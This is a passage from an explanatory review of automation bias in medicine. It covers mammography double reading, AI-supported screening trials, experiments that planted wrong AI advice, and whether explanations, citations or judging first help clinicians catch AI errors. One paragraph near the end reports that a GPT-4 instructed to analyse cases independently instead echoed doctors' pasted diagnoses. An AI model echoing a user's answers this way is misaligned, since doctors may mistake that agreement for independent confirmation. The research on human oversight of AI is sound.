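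The two readers tended to agree less often the more years of experience the second had over the first (correlation −0.395). If agreement depended only on how similar their skills were, it wouldn't matter which of them read first. The pattern suggests that second readers deferred to more experienced first readers, although the records don't show which second readers had chosen to look at the first verdict.

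De Vries and colleagues found no association between a pair's agreement and its recall or cancer detection rates. This is only weakly reassuring, because the 712 cancers average about nine per pair and the study didn't include interval cancers. Agreement most clearly affected workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. A manager who tracked only the number of cases sent to arbitration could easily mistake a second reader's deference to the first for efficiency.

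However, De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified second readers see the first opinion so that they can learn from it.

### Blinding as a remedy, and its limits

*Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* gives the usual advice for avoiding alliterative error, which is to read the images and make a diagnosis before turning to earlier reports. Blinding the second reader enforces this order. This was cumbersome with film, though with digital images it can be a software setting. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes Dutch second readers in the film era who simply tried not to see the first opinion.

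Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding the second reader to the first reader's verdict in centres that arbitrate disagreements. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), which predate the English analysis, favour double reading with consensus or arbitration but suggest formal blinding only for research.

Blinding is practical in screening because reading is quick. The European Commission's panel put the average reading time for a digital mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds. Blinded review of a discharge letter would take far longer.

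The second readers who copied false alarms could see all the images, so missing evidence can't explain the copying. A reviewer who sees only part of the evidence has less to check the verdict against and may rely on it more, but screening records can't show how much more.

The first verdict in these studies also came from a colleague, often one whose experience the second reader could judge. People may defer more or less to a machine than to a colleague. De Vries and colleagues mention an experiment in which wrong AI opinions swayed radiologists, especially inexperienced ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers who know that an AI read first with those who follow a radiologist.

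## Breast screening: an AI as one of the two readers

An AI can replace one of the two people who read a mammogram, or join them as a third reader. The human readers then have to consider the AI's score, mark or verdict, which they may see before or after their own reading. These arrangements differ a good deal. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pools three prospective trials but advises against using the pooled result, because each trial was designed to answer a different question.

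### The MASAI trial

The main randomised evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. An AI system called Transpara gave each exam in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of exams that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

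The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious regions, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. The AI flagged roughly the top 1% of exams as extra high risk. The radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The final results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, appear here with the earlier counts:

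| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and screening found more cancers without a clear rise in false alarms. This is a good result, but the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates how far the AI reduced interval cancers, which surface between screenings. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11 that could easily be chance, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Most of those extra cancers would presumably have surfaced at a later screening or, in some cases, not at all. Many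 were small invasive tumours, so finding them early may well help.

### Human checking inside the trial

MASAI compares two ways of organising screening, so its results measure the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI. Their combined sensitivity of 80.5% could mean that the radiologists caught most of the AI's errors, or that the AI made few errors.

Some clues come from an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, which breaks down the AI group by score:

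| AI score | Exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, without the extra flag | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, flagged as extra high risk | 490 | 136 | 278 |

The six cancers in the lowest group may mean that the AI rarely gives a cancer a low score, or that radiologists who knew the score was low overlooked others. Counting the interval cancers among these women would help to distinguish the two explanations.

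The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected that readers who knew cancer was unlikely would raise fewer false alarms, and that readers who knew it was likely would miss fewer cancers. This design makes use of the low-prevalence effect. But a cancer with a low score gets one reader instead of two, and that reader has little reason to expect it.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. But too much trust in a low score would lead to missed cancers, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure. The final interval cancer rate is better evidence, and it suggests that the arrangement as a whole missed no more cancers than double reading did. This may not last, since good results could themselves lead readers to rely on the AI too much, as Lång and colleagues warn.

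Radiologists didn't follow the AI automatically. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women with the extra flag, despite the instruction, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues, who found a similar share in the full trial, take this as showing why a radiologist should make the final decision. They are probably right, but that depends on how many of the other 301 women had cancer. If almost none did, the radiologists caught about 300 false alarms, but they were wrong to override the AI for any woman who did have cancer.

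### Arbitrating between a colleague and an AI

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of direct evidence on people overruling an AI. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and kept the original first reader's decision in both arms. The second decision came from the original second reader in the human arm and from a Google system in the AI arm.

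Twenty-two experienced readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. One centre's rules sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other's sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. The pairs looked at the current mammograms and any earlier ones before they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes, which came without a score or an explanation.

Because the researchers knew which women developed cancer over the following 39 months, they could also count cancers that the original readers had missed. In the table, "before" treats a recall by either reader as a recall:

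| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers originally found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Adding the AI more than doubled the share of later cancers that at least one reader flagged, but arbitration removed nearly all of that gain. Of 136 interval cancers, the first reader or the AI flagged 44, and only 12 were still flagged after arbitration. The result is still favourable for a service that mainly wants to save work. Overall accuracy was about the same in both arms, and the AI arm needed 46% fewer initial readings, even after counting the women whose images the AI couldn't process, though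 it needed 53% more arbitrations.

The pairs dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, a catch rate of 74%. They also dismissed 93 of its correct recalls. Thirteen of these were for cancers that the original screening had found, 28 were for interval cancers and 52 were for cancers found at the next screening.

Of those 93 cancers, 13 were found at the original screening and 80 surfaced later. From the shares that Warren and colleagues give, the AI flagged roughly 330 of the cancers found at the original screening, so the pairs dismissed about 4% of them. (At one centre, though, cancers that both readers flagged went straight to recall.) The AI flagged only about 105 of the later cancers, so the pairs dismissed 76% of them, about the same as the share of false alarms they dismissed. The pairs clearly reviewed the AI's flags substantively when a cancer was visible enough for the original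 readers to find. For the later cancers, they seem to have been unable to tell the AI's correct flags from its mistakes.

### Right recall, wrong place

A recall can be correct for the woman even though the AI has marked the wrong spot. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI's boxes showed | Women |
|---|---|
| Cancer marked, no other boxes | 24 |
| Cancer marked, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
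| One of several cancers marked | 4 |
| Cancer not correctly marked | 36 |

In 36 cases, or 43%, the AI was right that the woman had cancer, but the pair correctly saw no cancer in the area it had boxed. Where the AI had found the cancer, it had often marked healthy tissue as well. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Other studies suggest that this is common with early cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the same Google system, tested at five UK services, flagged a quarter of the cancers that were later diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), but precisely located only 58% of those it flagged. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) reviewed another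 type of breast X-ray from 46 interval cancer cases. An AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

The harm that the 93 dismissals would have caused is also uncertain, because the study used old images and nobody was recalled. Some of these cancers may have been too small for further tests to confirm at the time, especially if a doctor had concentrated on the wrong part of the breast. Still, two experienced readers dismissed the cancer in 24 women even though it was correctly marked and there were no distracting boxes.

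### When earlier images help and when they mislead

The arbitrating pairs had more context than the AI, which analysed only the current mammograms. They could also see the woman's previous ones, if there were any. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so an earlier image can resolve a case that would otherwise look suspicious.

The same reasoning can lead a reader to dismiss a cancer that hasn't visibly changed. About 70 of the 93 women had earlier images, and the pairs reported that these changed their decision in about 46 cases. All of those cases ended in dismissal, so the earlier images apparently turned correct recalls into wrong dismissals. Warren and colleagues suggest that the readers saw no change between the images, or discounted the AI's opinion because they knew it hadn't analysed the earlier ones.

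That doesn't make earlier images harmful overall. In the AI arm, the pairs had earlier images for about half of the cases they arbitrated, and said the images changed the decision in 60% of those, or about 1,600 cases. More than nine in ten arbitrated cases were women without cancer, so most of the changed decisions concerned healthy women. The study doesn't report how many decisions changed to recall and how many to no recall, but many of the changes probably spared a woman an unnecessary recall.

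Of the 93 dismissed cancers, 75% had earlier images, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The earlier images may have misled readers, but the difference may also partly reflect which women go to arbitration. Human readers recall far more women at a first screen, when there are no earlier images for comparison, so women without earlier images are probably overrepresented among arbitrated cases. It would be more informative to compare the dismissed cancers with the correct AI recalls that the pairs upheld.

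Kelly and colleagues provide separate evidence that the AI lacked useful context. Among women attending their first screen, the AI recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. Among women who had been screened before, it still found more cancers but recalled more women than the human readers did. The AI's disadvantage in false alarms therefore appeared when the human readers had earlier mammograms for comparison.

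The remedies Warren and colleagues propose include giving the AI the earlier images and having it show the suspected type of abnormality and its level of confidence. At present, a reader who sees that a flagged spot hasn't changed can't tell whether the AI would have withdrawn its flag after seeing the older image, or whether it flagged the spot for a reason that doesn't depend on change.

The problem could arise outside radiology too. Suppose an AI warns that the discharge letter from the earlier example omits a blood thinner. A doctor who remembers the ward pausing the drug for a procedure might dismiss the warning because she has context the AI lacks. Her memory is accurate, but it only explains why the drug was paused in the first week, not why it is still missing.

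### An AI as a third reader

Another arrangement keeps both human readers and adds the AI afterwards. If the AI flags a woman whom neither reader wanted to recall, people look at her images again. Automation bias can't affect the first two readings if the readers can't see the AI's result.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added AI as a third reader for 15,356 women in Germany. Of the 115 cancers found, only the AI flagged 10. It missed 13, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, and the human readers found all 13. Readers who do the whole task themselves can find a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked, which is much harder for someone who only checks the AI's marks. But the extra reader increased the number of cases for the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838.

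*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that released the AI's opinion only when it recommended a recall and routine reading had not led to one. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. Just over half of the dismissals were because the images showed no notable change from earlier ones.

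The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged exams. A review this short can still be useful, since an ordinary mammogram reading takes only about a minute and three of the 11 cancers were found in these quick reviews. Longer reviews ended in recall more often, with 0.8% of those under 30 seconds and 31% of those over two minutes leading to one. This doesn't show that more time would have uncovered more cancers, because reviewers spend longer on images that look suspicious.

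A third set of figures comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. For exams that only the AI had flagged, the three studies compare as follows:

| Study | Share recalled after human review | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17% | 7% | 12 |
| Aberdeen | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
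| Sweden (ScreenTrustCAD) | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |

The German reviewers recalled about four times as large a share of the AI's flags as the other reviewers did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This suggests that the other reviewers weren't dismissing many cancers that a recall would have confirmed. The comparison is rough because the AI systems, thresholds and populations differed.

In ScreenTrustCAD, when a single radiologist had flagged the exam, the consensus discussion led to a recall 14.2% of the time, and 3.4% of the recalled women had cancer. Reviewers therefore recalled women three times as often on a colleague's flag as on the AI's, although the women recalled on the AI's flag were over six times as likely to have cancer.

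These figures are averages over the women the reviewers recalled, so they provide little information about the borderline cases that a more trusting panel would have added. They don't establish that the reviewers trusted the AI too little. The AI may flag a few obvious cancers and many obvious false alarms, in which case good reviewers would have a low recall rate and a high yield. The trial's researchers planned to check for interval cancers among the women the reviewers dismissed, which would be a better test. The Aberdeen study also lacked this follow-up.

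### When the AI reads first

When the AI reads first, the human's position is most like that of a doctor checking a drafted letter. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A random half of the cases came with the AI's marks, and the rest with marks from one of five other radiologists. All marks appeared as plain boxes. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and had the final say. Nobody saw earlier mammograms.

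Counting each breast separately, there were 1,760 second readings:

| First reader's result | Readings | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Correct finding | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly left unmarked | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Overall, the second readers corrected 48% of the wrong results and wrongly changed 5% of the right ones. Second readers in the Dutch and English screening records caught somewhat smaller shares of their colleagues' mistakes. Readers in the experiment were probably more alert than usual, because over a third of the women had cancer.

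On its own, the AI had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The abstract attributes higher figures to the AI, 85.2% and 79.5%, but these describe the final decisions after a radiologist had reviewed its marks. With a human first reader, sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.7% after the second reading, while specificity fell from 84.5% to 83.6%. Second readers therefore mainly removed the AI's false alarms, but mainly found cancers that a human first reader had missed.

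Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The counts in the table give the first readers a combined specificity of about 72%, but an even mix of AI and human readings should give about 78%. Small differences between the two groups therefore deserve little weight.

The odds of a correct final decision were about 25% lower when the AI had read first than when a human had, largely because the AI had raised more false alarms. When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI. They interpret this as radiologists looking more critically at the AI's opinions.

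Another possibility is that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses. A human first reader would probably not have marked many of the harmless deposits. A radiologist's false alarms are likely to involve findings that look suspicious to other radiologists too. Second readers could therefore correct more of the AI's errors than a human first reader's without being more sceptical of the AI.

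### Telling the reader that an AI made the marks

The experiment also randomised whether second readers knew who had read first. When they knew, the odds of a correct final decision were 42% higher. The reported "correction rate" also rose, from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages are probably shares of all readings in some part of the data. They can't be shares of the first readers' errors, since the second readers corrected nearly half of those.

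The odds combine cases first read by an AI with cases first read by a human, so they don't show that it helped second readers to know the marks came from an AI. Learning that a colleague had made the marks might have helped too. To find out, the researchers would have to report the effect of disclosure separately for each kind of first reader. The second readers had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, and the label "AI" might be much less useful without it.

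All 13 correct findings that second readers dismissed had come from the AI rather than a colleague. In six of these cases the reader didn't know that the AI had made the mark, so distrust of machines doesn't seem to explain those dismissals. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In one published example, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in the right breast and wrongly marked the left, and the second reader dismissed the cancer.

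## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Trials like MASAI can't separate the readers' catch rate from the AI's accuracy. To measure catch rates more directly, researchers select cases that an AI got wrong, or alter its advice, and see what clinicians decide. In most of these experiments the clinicians could see the evidence, so lack of access can't explain the errors they missed.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

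In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with software from Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them, missing 14 cancers and raising false alarms for 14 healthy women.

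On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI. On the AI's false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers cleared more of these healthy women with the AI's wrong marks than without them.

The researchers concluded that people may dismiss an AI's false alarms, but the readers may have been following the AI even when they seemed to dismiss them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm on it without AI, and two did with AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports an earlier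 experiment with Lunit software that counted an exam as positive only if it scored 40 or more. A reader already worried about a region could reasonably find a score of 35 reassuring.

Everyone read without AI first, so the fall in sensitivity and rise in specificity could have another explanation. Readers may have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round for some reason other than the AI. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have controlled for this. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly could also help distinguish the explanations, because general reluctance should lower sensitivity on those too, while trust in the AI should raise it.

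The eye-tracking results fit automation bias, but the differences are small. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract links them to the false alarms. The researchers also link them to the false alarms in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), where they describe a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks.

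A difference of 0.03 fixations per second is about one fixation every half minute, roughly the time a reader spent on a case. Losing one fixation could matter if it would have landed on the tumour. Otherwise, readers seem more likely to have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

The effect on a screening service depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI misses 150 of 1,000 cancers. If readers find 71% of those 150, about 44 stay missed, but if they find only 39%, about 92 do. To make up for that loss, the AI would have to help readers find 48 more of the other 850 cancers, a gain of nearly six percentage points. A good AI might manage that, and the higher overall sensitivity in the MASAI trial suggests that the benefits can outweigh such losses.

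These percentages don't directly predict results in ordinary screening, though. Forty of the 60 women had cancer, and readers working alone found most of the cancers that the AI had missed. In ordinary screening, people probably can't see many of the cancers that an AI misses either, so a missing mark would do less harm. These readers reacted to a missing mark, whereas English second readers were unmoved by a colleague's "no recall". The unusual mix of cases may also explain that difference, since a missing mark is more informative when two-thirds of the women have cancer.

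An AI's marks can also help radiologists look in the right places. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which 12 radiologists read exams from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at actual lesions, and their overall accuracy improved.

### Experience helps, but not enough

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported what looks like an even stronger effect. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in the breast. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

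| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group did much better than the others when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

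The gap between the last two columns overstates the harm. Some radiologists would have picked the wrong category without any suggestion, and some were right only because a correct suggestion helped them. Taib and colleagues' comparison with unaided reading is more informative. Dratsch and colleagues also scored the exact category, which is harder to get right than a decision to recall. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the supposed AI. Clinicians may come to trust real software in the same way, after it has been right for months and before it makes a serious mistake.

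### What the laboratory does to reviewers

People behave differently in these experiments than at work, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured by how much. They took 758 mammograms from ordinary screening at a Swedish hospital, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them again in pairs and discussed the exams that either reader had flagged, first without AI and, six weeks later, with it.

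| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The laboratory readers found many more of the cancers than the original readers had, but they also recalled a third of the healthy women. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually noticed it was common and unintentionally became readier to recall women. This is the low-prevalence effect in reverse. It may not fully explain the difference, because the original readers were different people and could also see earlier images, biopsy history and any symptoms the woman had reported. The laboratory readers probably raised some of their false alarms because they lacked this information.

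Whether AI assistance appears to help or harm depends on the baseline. It lowered the same radiologists' sensitivity in the laboratory from 81% to 75%, but 75% is still well above the 61% recorded in real screening. Neither comparison shows what AI assistance would do in real screening, where readers would start from a sensitivity nearer 61% and have little room to reduce false alarms.

For the same reason, laboratory catch rates probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. A doctor who suspects that many of the cases contain planted errors will object more often, to both right and wrong outputs. In ordinary work she may go weeks without seeing a serious error. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation more as it became more accurate, which would lower the catch rate further. Experiments could also understate catch rates, because mistakes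 in them harm nobody and volunteers may not try as hard. But the shift from 61% to 81% is large, and it happened among professionals doing a familiar task.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also recorded how individual readers changed their minds. After seeing the AI's output, readers withdrew 168 flags, 57 of them on women with cancer, and added only six. Nearly all the withdrawals involved findings that the reader had placed in the lowest category of suspicion, and readers were less likely to withdraw a flag when they had seen several signs of cancer. The AI seems to have influenced readers most when they were already unsure, which is also when a correct second opinion would be most useful.

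Clinicians adopted wrong AI advice less often in a trial where the errors arose naturally. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. By the trial's strict definition of harm, they adopted a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it was possible. That share would be higher if it excluded cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The 10% figure is still far below the rates in the mammography experiments, perhaps because researchers who pick or invent errors tend to choose plausible ones.

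### Drug alerts and chatbot diagnoses

Automation bias also affects decisions based on text. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students in their last two years of study each prescribed for nine patients. They saw no alerts for some patients, correct alerts for others and wrong alerts for the rest. When the alerts were wrong, the software failed to flag the patient's one dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

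| Alerts | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students caught 51% of dangerous medicines with no software but only 22% with software that failed to warn them, even though they had the drug reference at hand and knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong. Neither interruptions nor longer patient histories made automation bias noticeably worse. That may be because even the "simple" cases were hard for students, who missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in them.

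The same figures support using alerts. If the software missed 15% of dangerous medicines, students would miss about 19% of them overall, compared with 49% with no alerts. The software would have to miss nearly 60% before the students were better off without it. This assumes they would keep trusting such bad software, and it ignores the safe medicines they withheld because of false alerts. Experienced doctors presumably miss fewer dangerous medicines unaided, so they have less to gain from alerts.

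A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

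Blinded assessors gave the doctors with error-free advice an average score of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the doctors whose advice included errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

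### Explanations and citations

In a 2023 experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can spot an AI's bad reasons when it shows them. Clinicians used patients' histories, test results and chest X-rays to judge whether hospital patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

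The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered this to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that an AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have recognised these highlights as signs of bias.

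A newer experiment had a more encouraging result. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong by shifting them one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed these wrong recommendations in 36.1% of cases when the AI's advice came first, and in 17.8% with heatmaps.

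Two features of the study call for caution. The heatmaps always came in the third round, after the radiologists had already read every case twice. The researchers also changed the recommendations by hand, so if the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could have contradicted the altered advice. When an AI makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may appear to support the wrong advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less favourable test with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

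Chatbots often explain themselves by citing sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians who answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered first, then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the AI, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. What the physicians did when they and the AI disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

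| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues rightly see the 35% as a safety risk, but it was reasonable for the physicians to trust the citations. Across the two rows, when a citation seemed to support the AI, the AI was right in 121 of 144 disagreements (84%), so always switching to its answer would usually have helped. The physicians arguably made a worse mistake by mostly ignoring the AI when no citation seemed to help, because it was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements.

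The published counts also make it possible to calculate how well the physicians reviewed the AI's answers. They corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of 34%, and overrode 67 of its 644 right ones, or 10%. By the break-even formula, reviewers with these rates improve on the AI only if it is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and it was wrong 12.5% of the time. The physicians gained a lot from the AI, but accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, about five points higher than they achieved.

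The result for misleading citations is based on only 23 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomise which citations looked supportive. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see a passage as supportive. Even so, the experiment illustrates a problem with checking an answer against evidence the AI picked. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without settling the question. The physicians saw only the selected passages and weren't allowed to look anything up.

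### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. They still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. To find out whether committing first helps, researchers have to compare it with showing the advice from the start.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output along with the image. The other recorded a provisional judgement first, then saw the output and could revise. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their provisional answers.

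Judging first therefore protected the radiologists from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the AI. In this experiment, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Those who saw its output from the start still did only marginally better, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

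The extra step of judging first didn't make the work take longer, but radiologists who did it were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have been overconfident because they had already committed to a judgment.

Pesapane and colleagues found even less benefit from having radiologists judge first. Radiologists changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, compared with the 36.1% in which they followed the recommendation when it came first. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, because some readers who saw the advice first would have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas a revision clearly shows influence. The study also had only six readers, too few to establish that the order doesn't matter.

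For written diagnoses, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored about nine points higher. The researchers hadn't planted errors, and the AI alone outscored the average doctor, so following its advice usually helped. Among doctors who formed their own opinion first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

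That trial also found a problem specific to chatbots. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its own answers leaned towards them. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. As in double reading, the remedy is blinding, in this case by giving the AI the case without the doctor's answers.

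### Forcing people to think, and training them to

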